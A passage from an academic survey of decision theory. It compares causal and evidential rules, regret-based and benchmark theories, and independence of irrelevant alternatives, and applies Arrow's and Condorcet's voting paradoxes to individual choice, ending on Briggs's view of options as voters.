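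It isn't obvious why this reason exists only when C is available. A would be preferable to C, and C to B, in the relevant two-box choices whether or not the agent can take C now. Gallow can answer that a comparison with C matters only when the agent can take C. But the rule then depends on a view about which comparisons count as reasons, which someone who wasn't already trying to reconcile CDT with IIA might not share.

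The revised condition still forbids some things. If the diner assigns a fixed value to each dish, he can't rationally prefer steak to chicken, fish to steak and chicken to fish. Adding fish to the menu creates no cycle, so he still violates IIA. A cycle also can't arise for a causalist in any problem where her choice gives no evidence about the state, because each option then has a single causal expected value. The exemption therefore applies only to unusual problems, most of which involve predictors.

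Even among those problems, some theories fail the revised test. In Fortunate Prediction, the agent chooses from boxes F, F* and G. If the predictor expected F or F*, he put $50 in each of those two and nothing in G. If he expected G, he put $60 in G and nothing in the others. Given that the agent chooses F or F*, there is an 80% chance that the predictor expected one of those two. Given that the agent chooses G, there is an 80% chance that he expected G.

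| | Chance he expected F or F* | U(F) | U(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, F* and G equally likely | 0.6 | 30 | 24 |
| F and G equally likely, no F* | 0.5 | 25 | 30 |

CDT permits F when F* is available and forbids F when F* is not. F* is only a duplicate of F and creates no cycle, so CDT violates the revised IIA. Gallow's own theory satisfies it, because the theory starts from pairwise preferences and discards one only when it belongs to a cycle. A new option that creates no cycle therefore can't remove the preference that made an old option impermissible.

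The revised IIA can still show that a causal theory's verdicts on larger menus don't fit its own two-option verdicts, as it does for CDT in Fortunate Prediction, but it can't show that those two-option verdicts are wrong. The original condition, together with a ban on dilemmas, implied that an agent's strict two-option choices must never form a cycle. No New Cycles removes this implication, which is the part of the condition that conflicts with Minimal CDT. Whether there is a cycle also depends on which pairwise preferences are rational, and evidentialists and causalists disagree about that. An evidentialist is indifferent between any two boxes in Utility Cycle, so she sees no cycle there and will conclude that the causalist has violated even the revised IIA. The causalist, who accepts the cycle, will conclude that nobody has violated it.

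## Theories that weigh regrets, and what a third option does to them

Joyce weights each of the two regrets facing the agent in Damascus by its probability, and the weighted regrets are equal. Several recent theories compare the unweighted regrets instead. They favour the option that would compare more favourably with its rival once the agent had chosen it.

### The two-option rule

When there are only two options, Ralph Wedgwood, David James Barnett, Gallow and Podgorski all arrive at the same rule. The agent should prefer X to Y if

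U_X(X) − U_X(Y) > U_Y(Y) − U_Y(X).

The left side is X's margin, which is how much better X is than Y, supposing she chooses X. The right side is Y's margin over X, supposing she chooses Y. A negative margin is a regret. If the margins are equal, she may choose either option.

| | First option's margin | Second option's margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallow's two boxes | L: 90 − 100 = −10 | M: 20 − 10 = 10 | M |
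| Death in Damascus, with friends in Aleppo | Aleppo: 100 − 1,000 = −900 | Damascus: 0 − 1,100 = −1,100 | Aleppo |
| Psychopath Button | Press: −94.5 − 0 = −94.5 | Refrain: 0 − 8.9 = −8.9 | Refrain |

The rule never selects a strictly dominated option from a pair, because the dominating option's margin is positive and the other's is negative. It also ignores the agent's forecast of her own choice. Rearranging the terms shows that the rule favours X exactly when U_X(X) + U_Y(X) > U_X(Y) + U_Y(Y), so it chooses as CDT would if she thought she was equally likely to choose either option.

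Its supporters defend it in other ways. *Tournament Decision Theory* argues that each option brings its own evaluation of the pair, and neither evaluation has a better claim to guide the agent, so she should use both. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, starts from Gandalf's remark to Frodo that people don't decide what times they live in, only what to do with the time they have. He reasons that an agent likewise can't affect whether she is in a good state, so only the differences between her options within each state should count. Gallow thinks EDT is wrong to have agents seek good news about what the world has already provided, but that CDT is also wrong to leave out news about how much a choice would improve on it.

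The rule sometimes disagrees with both standard theories. Suppose a reliable predictor put $10,000 in box A if he expected the agent to take A. If he expected her to take B, he put $1,000 in B and paid $1 million into her bank account. EDT favours B, and CDT's verdict depends on what she expects to do. The rule favours A, because A's margin is about $10,000 and B's is about $1,000. Podgorski accepts this verdict, since it is hard to find any reason to take B except that doing so would be good news about the bank account.

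*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* gives a variant of the Psychopath Button in which the verdict is harder to accept. Paul's death is now worth −90, success is worth 100 instead of 10, and he is virtually certain that he is a psychopath if and only if he presses. The margins are −90 for pressing and −100 for refraining, so Paul must press. One could defend this verdict on the grounds that if he refrains, he will be confident that he has passed up something worth 100. But most people who think he shouldn't press think so because pressing would almost certainly kill him, and that is just as true with the larger prize.

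### A third city

The rule doesn't cover choices among three options. The simplest extension adds up each option's values across all the suppositions and picks the highest total. Podgorski knows of nobody who defends it, and a case called Brother in Babylon shows why. The agent can also go to Babylon, where Death's sadistic brother will torture and kill her. If Death predicts she will go there, he leaves her to his brother and takes a holiday in Aleppo. Death's predictions are practically infallible, so each column also gives the options' values on the supposition that she goes to the city he predicted.

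| | Death predicted Aleppo | Death predicted Damascus | Death predicted Babylon | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,300 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Go to Babylon | −500 | −500 | −500 | −1,500 |

Without Babylon, the totals are 1,200 for Aleppo and 1,000 for Damascus. Adding Babylon changes them to 1,300 and 2,000, which puts Damascus ahead, although nobody has any reason to go to Babylon. Adding up the rows is equivalent to using CDT with a probability of one third for each city, so it treats the agent as though she had a serious chance of going to Babylon, in which case Death would be in Aleppo.

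Another extension compares each option with the average of all the options, on the supposition that the agent chooses that option. This avoids the mistake in Brother in Babylon but fails in Sister from Babylon, where Death's sister is travelling from Babylon to Aleppo. If Death predicted Aleppo and the agent sets out for Babylon, the sister will catch the agent on the road and take her to Aleppo.

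| | Death predicted Aleppo | Death predicted Damascus | Death predicted Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |
| Average | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Aleppo falls short of the average in its own column by 300, Damascus by 200 and Babylon by 700, so the agent must go to Damascus. With only Aleppo and Damascus, both averages were 550, and Aleppo had the smaller shortfall (450 against 550). Adding Babylon lowers the average by 350 in the Damascus column but by only 150 in the Aleppo column, so Damascus now has the smaller shortfall.

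The same method can require a weakly dominated option. In Reunion in Babylon, Aleppo and Damascus both weakly dominate Babylon. But Aleppo falls short of its average by about 266 and Damascus by about 366, while Babylon equals its average because every option is worth −1 on the supposition that she goes there. The method therefore requires her to go to Babylon. This is awkward because the method was meant to preserve the case for M, and that case rests on dominance.

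### Benchmark theory

Wedgwood's theory develops the averaging method. It subtracts a benchmark B(K), the average value of the options in state K, from each option's value in that state. An option's score is

the sum, over all states K, of P(K | X) × (V(X, K) − B(K)),

and the agent should choose the option with the highest score. He has reasons for using an average instead of the best or worst value. Suppose each of two options would be better than the other if chosen, one slightly and the other dramatically. If the benchmark were the best value in each state, both would score about zero, and the theory would ignore the difference. If it were the worst value, pressing the button and refraining would tie whenever Paul's choice settled whether he was a psychopath.

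Wedgwood saw that terrible options would distort the average. At any moment, a person could give all her money to the politician she most despises, and this shouldn't affect what else she ought to do. He therefore leaves out options that the agent is virtually certain she will never choose, and any option that another dominates, even weakly. This excludes Babylon in all three cases. He argues that this isn't ad hoc, because a dominated option does worse than the option that dominates it wherever the benchmark lies and whatever the probabilities are, provided none is zero.

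Podgorski objects that an evidentialist could obtain M in the same way, by throwing out L before calculating. People feel free to ignore absurd options because they assume that a sound method would never select them, but this theory has to exclude them to avoid selecting them. The exclusion can also depend on a tiny difference in value. If dying in Babylon when Death predicted Babylon is worth −0.99999999999 instead of −1, going there is no longer dominated, and an option that was too absurd to consider becomes the only permissible one.

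*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* contains a case with no dominated options to exclude. The agent can press a red button, a green button or neither. Her twin has the same options, and she is confident that they will make the same choice.

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
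| Press neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |

Red is the only ratifiable option and has the highest D. But the scores are 5 for red, 0 for green and 10 for neither, so benchmark theory requires her to press neither and win nothing. Pressing neither scores well only because pressing green would turn out so badly if her twin pressed neither. This seems a more serious problem than Babylon, because a better definition of "absurd" wouldn't obviously solve it.

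Wedgwood accepts that his theory violates IIA, and gives an example with three boxes. He thinks an option's merit lies in how it compares with its alternatives in the same state, so changing the alternatives changes the problem. He keeps a weaker requirement, that someone who considers only some of the options on a menu should rank them as they would if they considered all of them. His theory meets this requirement because it uses the whole menu to set the benchmark.

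| | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Chance of state 2 if she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 | 900 | 0.9 |
| Box B | 2,000 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Box C | 0 | 1,800 | 0.1 |

In choices between two boxes, the theory ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, so any choice from all three must conflict with one of these rankings. Wedgwood doesn't work out the three-box verdict, but his exclusion rule settles it. C weakly dominates A, so the rule excludes A, and the theory ranks B above C. The agent must therefore take A when only A and B are available, but B when C is available too, even though she may not take C. Wedgwood wanted to prevent absurd options from causing this kind of reversal.

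In *A critique of benchmark theory*, Bassett (2015) argues that benchmark theory is committed to both endorsing and rejecting IIA. Wedgwood had said in a note that he can consistently let reasonable options affect the ranking while denying that absurd ones do, but he needs a principled way to separate them. Bassett also thinks the exclusion of weakly dominated options is poorly motivated and may conflict with game theory. Such a conflict could arise in a game where two players each win $1 if both choose Up, and nothing otherwise. Down is weakly dominated, but both choosing Down is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching if the other chooses Down.

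### Keeping to pairs

Barnett calls his view graded ratifiability. According to Gallow, it applies the two-option rule to every pair of options and says nothing more about preference. A third option can therefore never change whether the agent should prefer X to Y. The view gives up the requirement that preferences not form cycles, as Gallow shows with boxes P, Q and R. A predictor who is right 80% of the time, and equally likely to make either mistake, put $50 in R if he expected P, $150 in P if he expected Q, and $100 in Q if he expected R. Let N(X, Y) be X's margin over Y minus Y's margin over X. Then

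- N(P, Q) = 5 − (−110) = 115
- N(Q, R) = 5 − (−75) = 80
- N(R, P) = −10 − (−25) = 15.

The agent should prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Barnett recognises this cycle and accepts it, because he thinks rational preference consists only of the pairwise comparisons. Podgorski notes that Barnett doesn't try to turn these comparisons into a theory of what to do. This makes the cycle easier to accept, but someone choosing among all three boxes still has no advice.

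Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational and perhaps impossible. Someone who would readily trade R for Q and Q for P is already prepared to trade R for P, so she can't also be disposed to trade P for R. His 2020 theory removes the cycles as follows:

1. List the preference that the two-option rule supports for each pair, starting with the one that has the largest N.
2. Go down the list and strike out any preference that would complete a cycle with those already kept.
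3. Rank the options by the preferences that remain, and choose the top one.

In the example, he removes the preference for R over P, which is the weakest, so the agent should take P. If several preferences are equally strong, he considers different ways of ordering them and permits any option that comes out first under at least one suitable ordering. He adapted the method from a voting system devised by Nicolaus Tideman.

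On this theory, an option that beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison always ranks first. Adding a duplicate option also makes no difference, whereas CDT's verdict in Fortunate Prediction changed when a duplicate box was available.

The theory violates both ratifiability and dominance. Gallow rejects ratifiability because of a game like the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, in which the only ratifiable option pays $1 and each of the others pays $9. He rejects dominance because of the Semi-Frustrator, a case Spencer and Wells devised. The agent points to a black or a white box and receives its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box she didn't expect the agent to choose. The predictor is always correct if the agent points with the left hand, but only half the time if the agent points with the right hand. Using the right hand costs $1.

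| | She predicted black | She predicted white |
|---|---|---|
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | −$1 | $99 |
| White, right hand | $99 | −$1 |

Whichever box the agent chooses, using her left hand is $1 better in both states. But people who use their left hand win nothing, while those who use their right hand win $49 on average. Under the two-option rule, she should prefer each right-hand option to pointing at the other box with her left hand, with a strength of 98. She should also prefer the left hand to the right for the same box, with a strength of only 2. These four preferences form a cycle, and once Gallow has removed it, the agent may point to either box with her right hand.

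Gallow considers this acceptable because every option here has an alternative that the agent has some reason to prefer. "Everyone's sin is no one's sin," he writes. He compares the case to one in which God offers someone as many days in heaven as the number she names. Every number is dominated by a larger one, but surely she may name some number. The comparison isn't exact, because in the Semi-Frustrator only the right-hand options are dominated. The objection to a left-hand option is that an agent who chooses it will be certain that the money is in the other box. A causalist who takes M because it dominates L may not think this is as serious a fault as being dominated. But she can accept Gallow's theory and still take M, since the theory never selects a dominated option when there are only two.

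### A tournament of options

Podgorski also compares options in pairs, but treats the comparisons as matches in a tournament. X defeats Y if X wins under the two-option rule. The permissible options are those in the top cycle, the smallest set in which every member defeats every option outside the set. In all three Babylon cases, Aleppo defeats both other cities, so it is the only permissible option.

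This definition guarantees that the theory never requires a dominated option, and permits one only if it also permits the option that dominates it. It also guarantees that adding a dominated option never makes a permissible option impermissible. The theory violates IIA, as its verdict on Three Crates showed. Podgorski thinks this is fair because the result of each match stays the same when options are added or removed, and when the matches form a cycle, no option is clearly better than the rest.

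Gallow's theory and the tournament both give the popular answer in all five counterexamples to the rules based on ratifiability: Newcomb's problem, the Psychopath Button, the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, Dicing with Death and the Frustrater. But this success depends partly on the numbers. With a perfect predictor and $100 divided between the Frustrater's boxes, the envelope's margin against either box is 40 − 50 = −10, and a box's margin against the envelope is 0 − 40 = −40. If the predictor divides $200 instead, the envelope's margin falls to 40 − 100 = −60. Both theories then recommend a box over the envelope, even though the envelope certainly contains $40 and whichever box she takes is certain to be empty.

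*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* has another game with a twin that raises the same problem.

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

Pressing neither button guarantees $60, and pressing green always pays less. The next table gives the verdicts on this game, the earlier button game (where red wins $10) and three other cases.

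| | Average benchmark | Average benchmark without dominated options | Gallow | Tournament, top cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reunion in Babylon | Babylon | Aleppo | Aleppo | Aleppo |
| Semi-Frustrator | Right hand | Left hand | Right hand | Any |
| Three Crates | A | C | A or B | Any |
| Buttons, $10 for red | Neither | Neither | Red | Any |
| Buttons, $60 for neither | Green | Red | Red | Any |

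The top cycle is a very permissive way to pick winners, and Podgorski adopts it only for illustration. One alternative, the uncovered set, drops an option X if some rival Y loses only to options that also defeat X and does better than X in at least one match. In the $10 game, this leaves only red. In the $60 game, it drops nothing, because red defeats "neither", "neither" defeats green, and green defeats red, so all three have equally good records.

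None of the four methods in the table requires the agent to take the guaranteed $60, and the only one that permits it also permits green. A better way of combining the pairs wouldn't solve this problem, because it arises even with a single pair. Suppose the green button is broken, so that she and her twin can only press red or do nothing. Red's margin is 5 − 60 = −55, while the margin for doing nothing is 60 − 200 = −140. Wedgwood, Barnett, Gallow and Podgorski must all favour red, although she is confident that pressing it will win her only $5.

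## Impossibility theorems from social choice applied to one person

Gallow and Podgorski both borrow from voting theory. Gallow adapted a voting system to remove cycles. Podgorski's top cycle is what voting theorists call the Smith set, which Dasgupta and Maskin use in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (2020) to pick a winner when majority preferences form a cycle. These methods carry over to decision theory because voters' rankings of candidates can produce the same kind of cycle as an agent's pairwise preferences. Several authors have also applied voting theory's impossibility results to the choices of a single person.

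### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet described the basic problem in 1785. Suppose three voters rank the options x, y and z as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | y | z |
| Voter 2 | y | z | x |
| Voter 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. The majority therefore prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, although each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever option wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other option.

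### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some method other than majority voting could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out five conditions that he placed on any method of combining several people's rankings into one:

1. Universal domain: the method gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Ordering: the combined ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive, so if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.
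3. Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the combined ranking puts x above y.
4. Pairwise independence: how x and y compare in the combined ranking depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no method meets all five when there are at least three options. Majority voting meets every condition except ordering.

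Arrow called the fourth condition, pairwise independence, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from the IIA of the earlier sections. IIA compares a larger menu with a smaller one, whereas pairwise independence keeps the menu fixed and changes the voters' rankings. Dasgupta and Maskin give a version of the theorem that uses a condition like IIA instead. Their version also requires that the method treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and almost always produce a single winner.

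The conflict is easiest to see with three voters and a method that treats voters alike and options alike. Suppose two voters prefer x to y and one prefers y to x. By pairwise independence, the method's ranking of x and y can depend only on this 2–1 split, so it must resolve every such split the same way.

- If it sides with the majority, Condorcet's rankings produce a cycle.
- If it sides with the minority, they produce the same cycle in reverse.
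- If it declares a tie, let two voters rank the options x, y, z and the third rank them z, x, y. Then x ties with z, and y ties with z, so by transitivity x ties with y. But all three voters prefer x to y, so weak Pareto puts x above y.

Arrow's theorem doesn't assume equal treatment, so its proof needs more steps. We can start with a group whose shared preferences always prevail, since weak Pareto makes the whole electorate such a group. We can divide the group in two and let one part rank the options x, y, z, the other part y, z, x, and everyone outside the group z, x, y. The whole group prefers y to z, so y ranks above z. If x ranks at least as high as y, then x also ranks above z, which only the first part wanted. Otherwise y ranks above x, which only the second part wanted. Either way, one part prevails against everyone else on some pair of options. Weak Pareto, transitivity and pairwise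 independence then imply that it prevails on every pair. Repeating the division with that part eventually leaves a group of one, who is a dictator.

### Criteria as voters

The proof also works if the voters are replaced by the criteria one person uses to compare her options. May (1954) used this idea in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* to explain why people sometimes have circular preferences, and argued that utility theory therefore can't represent many of the preferences people actually have. Arrow returned to the subject in a 1986 book with Hervé Raynaud, *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*.

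Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* gives the example of someone who compares three universities on three criteria of roughly equal importance.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | A | B | C |
| Teaching | B | C | A |
| External impact | C | A | B |

Suppose someone compares universities A, B and C on several criteria, and prefers whichever of two is better on most of them. She can then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nurmi doesn't think this makes her irrational, because her grounds for preferring A to B differ from her grounds for preferring B to C. In *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) conclude that circular choices between risky options can also be justified.

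An agent who prefers whichever of two risky options is more likely to turn out better can have cyclic preferences. Suppose three states are equally likely, and her choice is no evidence about which one is actual. X pays 3, 1 and 2 in the three states, Y pays 2, 3 and 1, and Z pays 1, 2 and 3. She prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, because in each pair the first option has a two-thirds chance of paying more. But all three pay 2 on average, so both EDT and CDT rank them equally. The cycle arises because she counts the states in which one option pays more than the other and ignores how much more it pays.

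Majority counting can cause problems even with two options, where Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. In another of Nurmi's examples, someone has to choose between two applicants, A and B, for a post, and three advisers say which applicant is better in each of three areas.

| | Research | Teaching | Funding | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | A | B | A | A |
| Adviser 2 | A | A | B | A |
| Adviser 3 | B | B | B | B |
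| Majority | A | B | B | |

Two of the three advisers favour A overall, but B is ahead in two of the three areas. The appointment therefore depends on whether one counts by adviser or by area first.

Some of Arrow's conditions are more plausible than others when applied to criteria. Weak Pareto rules out choosing an option that is worse than another on every criterion, which is hard to reject. Non-dictatorship is less compelling. Someone choosing a medicine might reasonably compare safety first and look at price only when two medicines are equally safe. Safety is then a dictator in Arrow's sense, but nobody is wronged. Allowing a dictator doesn't help in Nurmi's university case, because no criterion there is important enough to override the other two.

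### Past and future selves as voters

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers people whose values change over time. Aneri can become either a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work suits her present values better because it allows her more self-direction. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Pettigrew treats her past, present and possible future selves as a group whose attitudes she has to combine. (Briggs also treats possible future selves as voters, but has them vote on a single choice.)

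In the one-person case, a dictator is a self whose preferences always decide. Pettigrew thinks there shouldn't be one, because Aneri should be able to weigh how well each career fits the values she would have against how well it fits the values she has now. He gives up pairwise independence instead, for a reason that comes from the Borda count, a voting method in which, with five options, each voter's favourite gets five points, the next gets four, and so on. If one of her selves ranks police work first and library work last of five careers, that is a rough sign of a stronger preference than if that self ranks them first and second. Pairwise independence prevents a method of combining the rankings from using this information.

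In elections, the Borda count gives voters a reason to lie, since they can help their favourite by ranking its main rival last. Aneri's selves can't do this because the method uses their true preferences. Pettigrew mentions that a present self who wants to join the police could deliberately cultivate a dislike of books, so that library work scores fewer points. But he doubts that people can manage their preferences this way, and doesn't think the possibility is a strong objection to the method.

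### Choosing without probabilities

An agent may also have to choose without any probabilities for the states. Each state then resembles a voter, since its outcomes determine a ranking of the options. In *Games Against Nature* (1951, printed in 1954), Milnor studied which axioms each of several rules for such choices meets.

Four well-known rules are the following.

- Maximin chooses the option with the best worst outcome.
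- Hurwicz's rule scores each option at α times its best value plus (1 − α) times its worst, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures optimism.
- Minimax regret subtracts the option's value in each state from the best value available in that state, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- Equal weighting treats all states as equally probable and chooses the option with the highest average.

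Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can meet these five conditions, most of which come from Milnor:

1. The ranking of options is transitive.
2. If only two options are available, and they differ only in that the outcomes of two states are swapped, they rank equally, provided that the agent thinks neither state more probable than the other.
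3. Adding an option to the menu doesn't change how the others rank.
4. Splitting a state into two states with the same outcomes doesn't change the ranking.
5. An option that weakly dominates another ranks above it.

The third condition is stronger than IIA, because it protects the whole ranking. The proof uses three options.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
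| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose first that only X and Y are available and that states 2a and 2b are a single state, 2. X is then worth 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and Y is worth 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so they rank equally by the second condition. Splitting state 2 and adding Z doesn't change this. Now suppose that only Y and Z are available, with all three states. They differ only by a swap of states 1 and 2b, so they rank equally, and adding X doesn't change that either. By transitivity, X and Z rank equally, even though Z weakly dominates X.

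The same table shows where each rule fails.

| | Verdict on X, Y and Z | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | All equal, with a worst value of 1 | Weak dominance |
| Hurwicz's rule | All equal, with a score of 1 + α | Weak dominance |
| Minimax regret | All equal, with a largest shortfall of 1 | Weak dominance |
| Equal weighting | Y and Z (5/3) above X (4/3) | Splitting states |

Minimax regret also breaks the condition about adding options. Consider options A and B, and then a third option, C.

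| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest shortfall without C | Largest shortfall with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 11 | – | 8 |

Without C, the best values in the two states are 8 and 4. A falls short by 4 in state 2, and B falls short by 6 in state 1, so the rule picks A. Adding C raises the best value in state 2 to 11. A's shortfall there becomes 11 and B's becomes 7, so the rule picks B. This switch violates IIA as well.

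Gallow's exemption for cycles doesn't apply here, because minimax regret's preferences between pairs of options contain no cycle. It prefers A to B and C to both, yet it picks B from the full menu. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that minimax regret meets a weaker condition, under which a new option can't affect the ranking of the others if in every state some existing option is at least as good as it. C is strictly better than A and B in state 2, so the weaker condition allows adding C to reverse their ranking.

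Breaking maximin's ties by the next-worst outcome puts Z above X, as weak dominance requires, but it also puts Y above X, although the two rank equally before state 2 is split. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* describes a rule that lists an option's values from worst to best and gives a weight to each place in the list. If every weight is positive, the rule respects weak dominance, but the middle weight also puts Y above X.

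A defender of maximin could instead require only that an option rank above those it strictly dominates. Maximin meets this weaker requirement and the other four conditions. But the conflict returns if we add column linearity, another axiom Milnor used, under which adding the same amount to every option in one state leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, maximin ranks an option worth 1 in both states above one worth 0 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. If we add 10 to both options in state 1, the first is worth 11 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the second is worth 10 and 5, and maximin ranks the second higher. Puppe and Schlag think column linearity has little intuitive appeal, so the defender of maximin may be willing to reject it.

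They also find a gap in Milnor's argument for maximin. Suppose a firm may face a recession or a boom. One plan yields 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another yields 1 and 10. Maximin ranks the second plan higher. But if every possible result in a boom is better than every possible result in a recession, the condition about swapping outcomes never applies to the two states. A rule that ranks plans only by their results in a boom then satisfies all the axioms Milnor used to single out maximin, and it ranks the first plan higher.

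Gustafsson would give up the condition about splitting states, which equal weighting is known for violating. Suppose one option is worth 8 and 2 in two states, and another 1 and 7. Their averages are 5 and 4, but if we split the second state in two, the averages become 4 and 5 and the ranking reverses. Ken Binmore considers this fatal to equal weighting, but Gustafsson replies that every rule meeting the other four conditions must also depend on how we divide the states. This is a good defence of equal weighting against its rivals, though it doesn't tell the agent which division to use. Gustafsson suggests distinguishing two states whenever some possible option has different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably create an enormous number of states.

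### The escape through numerical scores

A standard way to escape Arrow's theorem is to give the method more information than rankings. Suppose each voter scores every option, and a score of 7 means the same whoever gives it. We can then rank the options by their average scores. The resulting ranking is always transitive and respects unanimous preferences, and no voter is a dictator. How two options compare depends only on their own scores, so the method keeps a form of pairwise independence. But it drops the requirement that the comparison depend only on how each voter orders the pair.

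Pettigrew has an example with two groups of three voters, who could equally be the selves of two people.

| | First group | Average | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 10, 4, 7 | 7 | 5, 1, 6 | 4 |
| Option b | 1, 5, 3 | 3 | 4, 10, 4 | 6 |

In both groups, the first and third voters prefer a and the second prefers b. A method that uses only rankings must give the same result for both groups, but the average is higher for a in the first group and for b in the second, where one voter has much more at stake than the others.

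Arrow rejected this escape because he thought comparisons between different people's utilities were meaningless. Scores also give voters a reason to exaggerate. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a voter who thinks two candidates deserve 8 and 7 out of ten but should report 10 and 1 to help the first win. Both worries seem less serious for one person's criteria. There is no voter to exaggerate the score for teaching quality, and she can ask herself how much teaching quality she would give up for better research.

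However, numbers aren't enough if they are on different scales. Suppose university A produces 1,200 publications and 2,000 degrees a year, and B produces 900 publications and 2,400 degrees. If we add the figures, B scores higher, by 3,300 to 3,200, but if a publication counts for as much as two degrees, A scores higher, by 4,400 to 4,200. Someone who has no view about how many degrees a publication is worth can't compare scores across the two criteria, however precise the figures are, so Arrow's problem remains.

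She could create a common scale by giving the best university on each criterion 1 and the worst 0. Her ranking of A and B would then depend on which other universities are available, and even adding one that is worse than both on both criteria could change it.

| University C | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 publications, 1,900 degrees | 1.20 | 1.75 |
| 800 publications, 0 degrees | 1.83 | 1.25 |

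She could avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, but her choice of ends would then set the exchange rate between publications and degrees, which she didn't know. Someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct may have similar difficulty comparing the stakes under each theory. Pettigrew argues that a person can compare utilities between her different selves, so he thinks the escape is available to Aneri.

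A conflict also remains when the voters' scores are comparable but their beliefs differ. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Isaak and Jeremy are choosing between two restaurants, Silvio's and Thai Garden, and don't know which of two menus each will serve. Isaak gives the first pair of menus a 10% chance, and Jeremy gives it a 90% chance.

| | Silvio's, first menus | Silvio's, second menus | Thai Garden, first menus | Thai Garden, second menus |
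|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaak | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Jeremy | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Isaak's expected values are 2.1 for Silvio's and 1.9 for Thai Garden, and Jeremy's are 3.7 and 2.9, so both prefer Silvio's. But if we average their probabilities and their values separately and then calculate expected values, Silvio's gets 2.5 and Thai Garden gets 4, which violates weak Pareto. Averaging their expected values would still rank Silvio's first, but their agreement may not deserve much respect, since it rests on contradictory beliefs. The same could happen with a person's selves if her beliefs change along with her values.

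In Milnor's problem, the agent has comparable scores, because every outcome is on her own scale of value, but she lacks a way to decide how much weight each state should get. Probabilities would supply the weights. If states 1 and 2 each have probability one half, and state 2 splits into two states of probability one quarter each, X and Y are worth 1.5 before and after the split, and Z is worth 1.75. The ranking is transitive and respects weak dominance, and the argument that Y and Z rank equally no longer applies, because state 1 is now more probable than state 2b.

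## Briggs's argument that decision rules face voting paradoxes

In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, Briggs argues that the counterexamples to EDT, CDT and benchmark theory have the same structure as the paradoxes of voting. Briggs compares a decision to an election among the agent's possible future selves. These selves all want the same things and differ only in their beliefs, because each has learned that she chose a different option. The selves whose preferences Pettigrew combines can also differ in their values.

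### Options as candidates and voters

Each option is a candidate and also supplies one voter, who is the self the agent would be if she had just learned only that she had chosen that option. The voter for option Y, "self Y", gives each option X the score U_Y(X) and ranks the options on her ballot by these scores.

Briggs motivates the comparison with a slogan of Jeffrey's: "Choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen." This is easy to follow if the agent would have the same opinion of her options whatever she chose, but it is much less clear what to do if her possible future selves disagree about the options and her choice determines which of them she becomes.

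In Gallow's two-box game, self L scores L at 90 and M at 100, and self M scores them at 10 and 20, so both rank M first. In Death in Damascus, each self votes for the city she did not choose, whereas in Skyrms's Nice Demon case each votes for the option she chose. The walker's two selves both score taking the umbrella at 5 and leaving it at 4, because her choice gives her no evidence about the rain.

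If a predictor never errs, self Y is certain that he predicted Y, so her score for X is what X is worth when he predicted Y. The predictor can set those amounts however he likes, so three options can produce any three ballots, including Condorcet's.

### Three ways of counting the votes

To write CDT as a voting rule, we can split the probability of each state according to what the agent might choose. P(K) is the sum, over all options Y, of P(Y) × P(K | Y). Substituting this into the formula for U gives

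U(X) = the sum, over all options Y, of P(Y) × U_Y(X).

CDT therefore adds up every self's score for X, after weighting each self by the probability that the agent will choose that self's option.

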